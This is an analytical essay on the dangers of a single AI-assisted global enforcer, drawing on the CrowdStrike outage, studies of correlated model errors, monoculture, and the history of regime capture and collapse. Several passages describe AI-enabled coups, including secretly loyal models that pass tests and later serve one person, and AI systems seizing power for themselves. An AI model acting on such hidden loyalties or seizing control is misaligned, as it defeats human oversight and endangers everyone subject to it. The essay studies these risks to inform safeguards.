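In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals canceled operations, and some emergency calls did not go through.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February the company had added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because the tests and the first few updates accepted any value for the twenty-first. The July 19 update was the first to require a specific value. The software tried to read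 that input from memory beyond the end of its data, and because it runs in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed.

Another program, the Content Validator, had checked the update before release. It also assumed there would be 21 inputs, so it approved the update. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing it: the feature had passed a stress test in March, earlier updates had worked, and staff trusted the validator. Neither the stress test nor the earlier updates had revealed the missing input. The company tried larger software changes on a small group of machines first, but it didn't do this with the update. Updates of this type were meant to counter new threats quickly, and an enforcer with only hours to stop a plot would have the same reason to skip a trial.

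CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand, start the computer from a USB drive, or attach its disk to a machine that still worked. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and shared information with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. By July 29, about 99 percent of installations of the affected type were back online.

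Recovery was possible because most of the world's computers had not received the update. It did not affect Macs or Linux machines, and it reached less than 1 percent of Windows machines. If every computer had run the same software, people would have had to start the repair using only the machines that were offline during those 78 minutes.

Outsiders could also question the company. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell noted that CrowdStrike had the largest share of its market, 17.7 percent, and cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. He also recalled that a 2007 update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, which CrowdStrike did only after its own outage. CrowdStrike could have learned from a competitor's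 mistake, but a sole enforcer would have no competitors to learn from.

The outage was easy to notice because the computers crashed. If a faulty update instead made every branch of an enforcer classify some harmless people as plotters, the branches would arrest them and appear to be working normally.

### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

An enforcer that relied on AI to watch everyone might seek independent opinions by using models from competing companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models differ. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. On the multiple-choice questions, they compared two models only where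 both were wrong, because accurate models often agree simply by being right.

On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An enforcer that bought the best model from each company would therefore get less variety than it expected.

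Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. An AI inspector that shared the branches' faults would approve their mistakes in the same way.

Forecasting is closer to what an enforcer does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and stayed about the same when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. According to earlier research that Spiro cites, the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula for the effective number, three models with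 a correlation of 0.77 count as 1.18 independent forecasters (Spiro puts it at about 1.3), and even an unlimited number would count as only 1.3.

All of these models are now old. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, more accurate models made more similar errors, so there is little reason to expect today's models to be more independent.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, and found no clear sign of it. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, human forecasts moved toward the answers the models later gave. But they also moved toward the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no significant influence. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some influence remains possible. These forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since the average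 squared error of their combined forecast was about half that of the best model.

Before ChatGPT, the human forecasters' biases already resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Spiro concludes that the models learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, but with only five areas the change may be due to chance. If Spiro is right, a human reviewer is a less independent check on an AI system than they seem. Metaculus forecasters at least find out when they were wrong, because every question eventually gets an answer, whereas an enforcer's staff would rarely find out what a detainee would have done if left free.

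Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that some of the measured correlation may come from the questions themselves. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of easy questions correctly but only 10 percent of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong half the time, so multiplying their error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 25 percent of the questions. They will actually both be wrong on 41 percent, even if their errors on any given question are independent. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation on the leaderboard with the 60 percent figure disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. On the other leaderboard some correlation remained, apparently because models from the same developers and families resembled one another.

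Reviewers may all fail on a case because it is hard rather than because they share training. This possibility affects the remedy more than the danger, since an innocent person is condemned either way. Reviewers with different training would correct errors that came from shared training, but a hard case, such as that of a chemist whose purchases resemble a bomb maker's, needs new evidence.

Jo and colleagues also found that monoculture is hardest to measure when it is most complete. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost vanished, because questions that all the models got wrong looked hard. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. A single global enforcer could compare only its own branches, so if all of them condemned the same people, it would probably conclude that the cases were clear.

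Running the same system many times would correct only some of its errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors from randomness in the learning process from errors caused by gaps in the data. Training a system repeatedly on the same data can quickly reduce the errors due to randomness, but if the data include nobody from some small group, every version may misjudge that group. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of missing it entirely, and reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a sample of about 4,600.

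### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

A shared method can make decisions worse overall, as well as making extra judges redundant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even when the method everyone adopts is more accurate and nothing unusual occurs. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates with some random error, or an algorithm that makes fewer errors. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

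Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In one standard model of random rankings, let a recruiter put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The firms' average hires are then worth:

| Method | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| A uses the algorithm, B a recruiter | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.6 | 123.6 |

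Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than before. The loss comes from the second hire, because the second firm takes the runner-up from a shared ranking that may be wrong, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And a firm that chooses second must do better if the firm ahead of it ranks candidates less accurately.

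An enforcer would have the same problem if it sent two teams to inspect suspected weapons laboratories from the same ranked list. The first team would visit the laboratory at the top and the second team would visit the next one, so neither would visit a dangerous laboratory that the list had wrongly placed near the bottom.

In the hiring example, the loss is less than half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in similar hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The two firms do best on average when only one of them uses the algorithm, but neither wants to be the one without it. A central enforcer could avoid the loss by ordering half of its teams to use a different method. But after a missed attack, it would find it hard to defend using a method it knew to be less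 accurate.

### The defense of monoculture

The strongest general defense of monoculture is *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* by Hedden and Raghavan (2026). Critics worry that if all firms use one algorithm, anyone it rejects will be unable to find work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing one may change who those ten are, but not how many. Sharing may also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

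This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed and each person can take only one. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this, and leave criminal justice to future work. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would probably leave more actors without a prize. Detention is more like the awards than like hiring, because nothing fixes the number of people an enforcer may hold, and condemning one person does not free another.

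Suppose 20 countries each wrongly bar 1 percent of chemists from laboratory work. If the countries' mistakes are independent, practically every chemist can work somewhere. If one enforcer applies a single rule in all 20, the same 1 percent can't work anywhere. Each country bars the same number of people in both cases, but under the single enforcer a chemist can't escape the mistake by moving.

Separate countries would not be fully independent either, especially if they used similar AI. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have gone without an interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20 percent got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 percent would have got none. Similar tools therefore remove much,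 but far from all, of the protection that separate decision makers provide.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a monoculture can combine many methods. In one set of simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates whose true quality they could only estimate. Firms that shared the average of many independent estimates hired the best people, firms that each used their own estimate came close behind, and firms that shared a single estimate did worst. An enforcer could likewise average the results of many different models. It might then make fewer mistakes than separate states that each relied on one model, but its remaining mistakes would apply to everyone.

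Someone would also have to keep producing the different methods. In a market, a firm profits by finding good people its competitors have overlooked, so it has a reason to look for new information. Hedden and Raghavan rely on this competition to limit the damage from monoculture. A sole enforcer would have no rival that could profit from proving it had condemned the wrong person. It would have to pay for its own dissenting methods, and it might drop any that kept disagreeing with the rest.

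Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a monoculture is that it may explore too little. They simulated 1,000 people who chose, one after another, between two options of unknown value. Each person took the option with the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an unlucky start could lead them all to abandon the better option. When the population was split into groups with separate records, it identified the better option more often. Hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all hire the same person and have to try others further down the list, but nothing forces an enforcer to release people it believes are dangerous.

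In the earlier example, an authority had about a 6 percent chance of being misled by bad luck into giving up on a mostly harmless group after ten releases. If it were the only enforcer, its error would apply to the whole world. Ten authorities with independent luck and separate records would have less than a one in a trillion chance of all being misled, and any that were not misled could correct the others.

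## Capture of the enforcer and the difficulty of removing it

An enforcer that began with good judgment and good values could still lose both if a faction, an ideology or its own interest in survival captured it. People under captured national governments have sometimes overthrown them, outlived them or left the country. A sole enforcer would close some of these ways out, but others would stay open as long as it depended on human staff.

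### A ruler whom nobody may judge

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an irremovable ruler in 1651, just after the English Civil War. In his account, people escape a war of all against all by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign. The sovereign promises nothing in return, so it cannot break the agreement. If it had made a promise, some subjects might accuse it of breaking its word. Any third party with the authority to settle that dispute would be the real sovereign. Without one, the two sides would have to fight, and everyone would be back at war. Hobbes admits that sovereigns may rule badly but thinks civil war is much worse. He allows subjects to resist an attempt to kill them, and says they owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them.

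Hobbes argued for a sovereign over each nation, but not over the whole world. He noted that kings also have no common power above them and keep their guns pointed at one another. But because they protect their subjects' work in the meantime, he thought this condition much less miserable than a war between individuals. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is right, and conflicts between states or crimes that states fail to stop could destroy civilization, then Hobbes's reasons for a national sovereign are also reasons for a global one.

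John Locke rejected absolute rule in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that people set up governments to get an impartial judge for their disputes. An absolute monarch commands an army and judges his own case, so his subjects have nobody to appeal to when he harms them. Locke compares people who accept this to someone who takes precautions against foxes but feels safe among lions. If a ruler betrays the people and refuses every verdict, Locke says they may judge for themselves and take up arms, which he calls an "appeal to heaven". His objection to absolute rule applies fully to a sole enforcer, but revolt may not be a workable remedy, because no rival could defeat the enforcer.

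Immanuel Kant considered a world monarchy in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) and preferred separate states, even though they might go to war. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Later critics of world government have mostly repeated his prediction of despotism. The collapse he predicted would make the despotism temporary, but it depends on distance weakening control, which surveillance and fast communication may prevent.

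### Four routes to capture

The people who guard an authority are well placed to take it over. Rome's Praetorian Guard existed to protect the emperor, but in 193 its soldiers murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. He ruled for about nine weeks, until a general from the Danube frontier marched on Rome, replaced him and disbanded the guard. His removal depended on an army that he and the guard did not control, and under a sole enforcer there would be no such army.

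Capture by a faction can also happen gradually. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, explains how a leader who starts as first among equals can become an invincible autocrat. The allies' only effective deterrent is the threat of rebellion. They can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, so they hesitate to risk one over a small grab for power. After several such grabs, the leader is too strong to threaten. Stalin rose this way, although Svolik thinks most leaders who try it fail. In a global enforcer, the head of surveillance might first win the right to appoint the officers and later the right to withhold files from the governing board, with neither step seeming worth a crisis.

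*Leadership Transitions and Survival* compares leaders who came to power in coups with leaders who manipulated the system to extend their own rule, and finds that the second group tends to stay in power longer. They may have been stronger to begin with. Still, the finding is a reason to worry about an enforcer's lawful chief at least as much as about outsiders who might seize it.

An ideology can take over an institution through its appointments, without anyone planning it. In Iran, the Guardian Council decides who may run for president, and in 2021 it approved seven of 592 applicants. An enforcer would have good reason to screen its staff, since a disloyal officer could help a plotter destroy a city. But if it promoted only people who believed wholeheartedly in its mission, after a generation or two nobody senior would be left to question how it interpreted it.

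The enforcer could also drift toward protecting itself. A disabled enforcer can't stop plotters, so officials could sincerely regard anything that might weaken it as a threat to the world. They might at first count only sabotage as such a threat, then add leaks, budget cuts and campaigns to abolish the enforcer. Emergency powers have often outlasted their original justification. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012.

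Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a federal constitution would stop such drift. Central power has grown in the United States, Canada and Australia, and constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. In the early twentieth century, fascists and communists exploited crises to take power in Italy, Germany and Russia. One reader of the economics site Econlib (2005) suggested that a would-be world despot would lack the usual excuse for extraordinary powers, a foreign enemy. The apocalyptic residual could provide another excuse, because its members would always exist, most people would never see them, and only the enforcer would know how many it had stopped.

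The fourth route to capture is through control of the machines that do the enforcing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or chief executive could order AI systems to obey them personally. A developer could train a system to be secretly loyal to someone, so that it behaved normally in tests and helped that person later. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Because AI systems help to build their successors, they could also pass a secret loyalty on to them.

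Such a coup would need fewer people. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent. If it needs only five, the chance is 77 percent. Under a system like the High-tech Panopticon, five people might be enough. Whoever controlled the program that chose which feeds the officers saw could hide a conspiracy from them and make its opponents look suspicious.

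The takeover could also happen faster than anyone could investigate it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions worked no faster than before. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. A parliamentary inquiry usually takes a year or two, so at that rate of progress its report on an enforcer would describe machines that were out of date by the equivalent of one or two decades.

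### How rulers have lost power

Once a faction has captured an enforcer, the chance of removing it depends on which of the usual methods still work. Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death, election or another regular procedure, and could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
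| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

**Foreign defeat** is the only method in the table that a sole enforcer rules out by definition. Vietnam drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia in 1979, and Tanzania did the same to Idi Amin in Uganda. But foreign intervention accounts for only 5 percent of the removals, so its absence alone would not make a global regime permanent. It matters more how many of the other removals depended less directly on the outside world.

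**The example of freer rivals.** In a chapter summarized by Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died and fell apart in 1991. If outside pressure explains this record, a world regime, which would have no outside rivals, could last much longer. Somin thinks that the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and that new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably inspired others in Latin America.

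Japan offers a rough test of Caplan's suggestion. From the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad and allowed only limited foreign trade. The dynasty ruled for 265 years. American warships forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, and the regime fell 15 years later, partly to domestic opponents who had bought Western weapons. One case can't prove that isolation kept the shoguns in power, but it fits Caplan's suggestion better than the view that closed regimes soon collapse by themselves. People under a sole enforcer could still compare it with the past, unless it also controlled the history books.

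Somin calls emigration "voting with your feet" and considers it better in some ways than voting in elections. One ballot almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas people who move get a different government and have good reason to choose carefully. Emigration can also bring down a regime. About 3 million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands more left that way, and the Wall opened two months later. Somin concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its provinces, but this would only let them escape a bad local government, not the global enforcer.

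**Removal by insiders.** Two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's count were removed by people inside the regime, as Khrushchev was in 1964. Such removals need no foreign rival, so they could also happen under a sole enforcer. A human tyrant ruling the world would probably have as much to fear from colleagues as other tyrants do. Insider removals become much less likely once a leader has gathered enough power. Svolik points out that a foreign invasion toppled Saddam Hussein, an uprising toppled Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

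A change of ruler may also change little for everyone else. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that democracy followed 45 percent of the revolts that toppled a leader, compared with 10 percent of the successful coups. Combining those rates with the numbers in the table, which cover slightly different years, gives about 20 democracies from 205 coups and 14 from 32 uprisings. A captured enforcer might therefore change hands many times and remain captured.

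Coups had also become rarer. In the 1960s and 1970s they removed almost half of all autocrats who lost office, counting those who died or left by regular procedures. In the decade before 2012 they removed fewer than 10 percent. The share removed by revolts had risen from 4 to 12 percent since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute part of the decline in coups to Western countries cutting off aid to governments installed by force. That pressure would also disappear in a world with one authority. Coups have since become more common again, with soldiers seizing power in several African countries from 2020 on.

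**Mass refusal to cooperate.** In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and a general strike stopped the city's transport and power. The coup collapsed within days. In Romania in December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu at a rally the government had called. As protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and he was under arrest the day after the rally. Bashar al-Assad ruled Syria for 24 years and survived a long civil war, but in late 2024 many of his soldiers abandoned their posts and rebels reached Damascus in less than two weeks. The rebels had organized in a province he did not control, on the border with Turkey. A single global enforcer would leave rebels no such refuge, but its soldiers could still abandon their posts.

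Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime can last only if it keeps finding successors who believe in it. A regime with freer neighbors falls behind unless its future leaders learn from them, but what those leaders see abroad may weaken their belief in the regime. Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the Soviet Communist Party had promoted for decades, toured Canadian farms in 1983 and saw how much better they worked than Soviet ones. General Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain and supervised his education, but Juan Carlos then helped turn the country into a democracy. A world regime would have no neighbors to keep up with, so it could shield its future leaders from every alternative.

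Caplan therefore warns of two developments: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement toward world government. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He adds that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be preparing the way for this greater one.

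### Replacing the people who might refuse

Of these methods, foreign defeat, foreign example and emigration depend on other states, while coups, mass refusal and succession depend on the people a regime needs in order to function. A sole enforcer staffed by humans would need a great many of them, and they would have families, friends and doubts. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16.4 million people in 1989. At the same ratio, policing 8 billion people would take about 44 million officers.

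AI could take over the work of police and soldiers, with programs watching surveillance feeds and armed drones making arrests. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed after an elite KGB unit called Alpha declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered. A machine trained to obey would have followed the order to attack.

Machines could also end a regime's dependence on the public. A strike works because a government needs workers and taxes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an unlikely but very harmful outcome in which AI with human-level abilities radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. In such an economy, the owners of the machines could carry on even if everyone else stopped working.

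Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and these systems would have no families to threaten. But copies of a single model would probably all make the same choice. In a human army, some units may fire on a crowd while others refuse, and those who refuse encourage the rest to do the same. An army of copies might stop a coup completely or carry it out without a single defection. The outcome would depend on how developers had trained the model and who could change it afterward, so safeguards against capture have to cover training as well as orders.

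### Preserving values by copying them

A regime that no longer needed people would still have to pass on its aims. Human institutions do this badly because teachers misunderstand doctrines, students rebel and founders die. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can, would remove these obstacles. They conclude that an institution with this technology could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

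They argue that a regime could store complex values in digital form, for example as an AI system that answers questions as the founders would have. Later judges could then ask the system what the founders meant, instead of guessing from a written constitution. The regime could keep many copies in different places and compare them regularly to find and repair damage. It could also give the daily work to AI systems that shared these values, and replace any that began to think differently with a fresh copy of the original. Such an institution would not age, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents could interrupt it, and a sole enforcer would have disarmed those opponents.

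Keeping several copies of a rule protects it well if the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption each year. A single copy's chance of surviving a thousand years unchanged is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. If the regime instead keeps seven copies, compares them once a year and restores whatever the majority contains, the rule is lost only if at least four copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about one in 3 million each year, so the rule has a 99.97 percent chance of surviving the thousand years. But one faulty update sent to all seven copies, like CrowdStrike's, could change the rule in a day.

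Digital error correction works against the kind that Popper and Deutsch wanted. It compares the present state with the original and treats every difference, even an improvement, as damage. If the enforcer of 1850 had stored its values this way, it would have restored slavery to its list of protected institutions each time an official removed it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in of this kind is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. The same method could preserve good rules, including one that guaranteed people the right to change all the others, but the founders would have to think of such a rule before the lock-in.

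### A model of capture and recovery

A simple model shows how much depends on the chance of recovery. Suppose that in any year a free government has a chance h of capture, and a captured one has a chance r of becoming free again. Let c be the long-run share of time that it spends captured. Over a long period, captures and recoveries must be equally frequent, so (1 − c) × h = c × r, and therefore

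c = h / (h + r)

If h is 0.1 percent, capture happens about once in a thousand years of freedom. The results for different values of r are:

| Yearly chance of recovery (r) | Average length of a capture | Long-run share of time captured |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 91% |
| 0 | Forever | 100% |

When recovery is possible, halving the risk of capture roughly halves the damage. For example, if the yearly chance of recovery is 5 percent, cutting the yearly risk of capture from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent reduces the long-run share of time under capture from 2 percent to 1 percent. When recovery is impossible, better safeguards only delay capture. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the chance that capture has happened reaches one half after 693 years, and halving the risk extends this to 1,386 years. The same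 holds in the model of rulers who choose their successors.

Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship each year. He puts the risk over a century at 37 percent, but that is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the risk is 63 percent. He suspects that the yearly risk could be well above 1 percent, because most of the world's people have never lived in a long-established democracy.

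Caplan's scenario requires r, the chance that a captured regime falls in a given year, to be very low. If r were 5 percent, the regime would have practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, r would have to be about 0.07 percent. A global tyranny would probably not reach that level just by having no foreign enemies, since many rulers fall to insiders, but it might if it had also replaced its officials with loyal machines.

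The model can also include the help that free states give to captured ones. Suppose that a captured state has a 5 percent chance of recovery each year while at least one other state is free, and only a 0.01 percent chance when none is. A single world state would then spend 91 percent of the time captured. Two states would both be captured about 16 percent of the time, and three would all be captured only about 0.4 percent of the time. So even a few independent states would provide most of the protection, as long as capture in one does not make capture in the others more likely. Often it would make it more likely, because a captured state may conquer its neighbors or copy its methods to them.

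All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has observed r for a world government, and it would probably change over time. It might fall as a regime eliminated its opponents, or rise as the regime grew corrupt and careless.

### Collective suicide

Hanson argued in 2018 that a world government could also destroy the civilization it governs. He compared it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. That person would need about a thousand safe months in a row to reach the age of 83. A civilization with one government would similarly need a far longer run of sane decisions to last for millions or trillions of years. The government could adopt a fatal policy because of a mistaken belief, and nobody outside would be able to stop it or survive it.

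If the chance of such a decision is one in 100,000 each year, the government has a 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting 100,000, and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. If several civilizations could each destroy only themselves, some would probably survive.

Two historical cases suggest that disobedience is an important protection against a ruler's worst decisions, one that an enforcer staffed by loyal machines would lack. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle and stopped planting because a prophecy had promised that the dead would rise and drive out the British. About 40,000 people starved, but a minority refused and kept their herds. In March 1945, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories, bridges and power stations. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officers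 and officials obstructed the order, so most of the destruction never happened.

The analogy with a changing mood probably overstates the danger. Governments usually change their minds more slowly than people do, and a well-designed one could require several votes over a number of years before taking a drastic decision. No suicidal cult has ever come close to ruling a large country. Nuclear war between states could already cause huge destruction, and a world government might remove that danger. The yearly risk from such a government would therefore have to be compared with the risk of war.

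Storing a world government's values digitally would also reduce the risk of it later adopting a fatal policy, because those values couldn't change, but it would lock in the founders' mistakes. For as long as it lasted, a world government would have to stay flexible enough to abandon a bad policy and steady enough not to adopt a fatal one.

### Why capture might not be permanent

Large empires have often broken up from within. Genghis Khan founded the Mongol Empire in 1206, but by 1260 two of his grandsons were fighting each other for the throne, and the empire soon split into four states. A global enforcer might divide in the same way, since each regional branch would have its own weapons, records and ambitious chief. A war between the branches could be terrible, but afterward there would again be rival powers and places to flee to. Identical AI systems with one set of goals would be less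 likely to split, although the people who controlled access to them could still quarrel.

AI could also make tyrants less secure. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argues that anyone who seized power through AI would have to trust the AI systems they used, and could not easily use people to control them. Systems with aims of their own could then take power for themselves. People could betray the tyrant too, and an engineer with access to the update server might replace a dictator more easily than a general with a tank division could. In either case the tyrant would fall, but the captured enforcer would have a new master, perhaps one harder to remove.

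Technology has helped both rulers and their opponents in the past. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media made revolts easier to organize, because people could see that others shared their discontent, but dictators used the same networks to track their opponents. AI might likewise help dissidents plan and communicate, but it would help them much less if a sole enforcer decided who could use it.

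Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, has argued that decisions in this century could shape an extremely long future, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. He describes his main discussion of it as hand-wavy and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

A permanent tyranny requires more than concentrated power. Someone must also capture the enforcer, replace the people who might refuse, preserve the regime's aims accurately and keep the system from splitting or losing control of its machines. If each of these four steps had a 50 percent chance of happening, given the ones before it, concentrated power would lead to permanent tyranny about 6 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure would be 41 percent. Somin guesses that even if a world government formed, the chance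 of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be far below 50 percent. He still thinks the risk is too great to accept, because people could not undo the result.

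## Building correction into a single authority

If the chance of recovery matters more than the chance of capture, the designers of a single authority would have to give people ways to stop it that still work after it has gone wrong. Constitutional governments have tried dividing power, limiting what it can be used for, setting time limits on it and making it subject to judges. If the enforcer is a machine, its designers could also try to make it accept correction.

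### Several keys to one system

The structured transparency that Bostrom suggests would require the consent of several independent parties and limit each official to the information needed for a particular decision. Cryptography can enforce this consent requirement. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, the secret key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each key holder receives one point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it, while two points leave every height possible. With five holders, any three could therefore unlock the system, but two could learn nothing about the key.

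Requiring several holders to unlock the system together protects mainly against capture. Suppose each of five holders has a 5 percent chance of going along with an abuse. If any three can unlock the system, the abuse succeeds 0.12 percent of the time. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but if each holder approves a justified operation 95 percent of the time, it would also block 23 percent of justified operations. Three of five is clearly the better rule here, as long as the holders are independent. A 1 percent chance that one party comes to control all five appointments raises the risk of abuse to about 1.1 percent.

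The workload could also defeat the arrangement. If the 8 million false alarms in the earlier example came over a year, the holders would face about 22,000 requests a day. They would soon approve requests in batches or let a program consent on their behalf. The keys protect only data and software. A police force that no longer respected the holders could arrest them or go back to using informers.

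Bostrom admits that someone might subvert a well-meant system while building it, and that its flaws might appear only after it had run normally for a while. Leaving it mostly idle until an emergency would not remove the danger. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that only a warrant could switch on. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people took over. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is a good reason to build early only if somebody would otherwise build the more dangerous one.

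### A short list of forbidden acts

Limiting the enforcer to a list of crimes that nearly everyone condemns would reduce the danger from mistaken values, but only while the list stayed short. The enforcer could still accuse the wrong people of those crimes, and a faction that captured the enforcer could ignore the list.

Preventive policing makes such a list hard to keep short. Nearly everyone condemns destroying a city, but to prevent it in Bostrom's story of easy nukes, the police would have to forbid owning a window pane, which hardly anyone condemns. The list of banned materials and research might grow with every discovery, even if the list of banned ends never did. The designers could require the same large majority to approve each new ban. That would keep the enforcer from expanding its mandate on its own, but a vote might take longer than the hours or days the enforcer had to respond.

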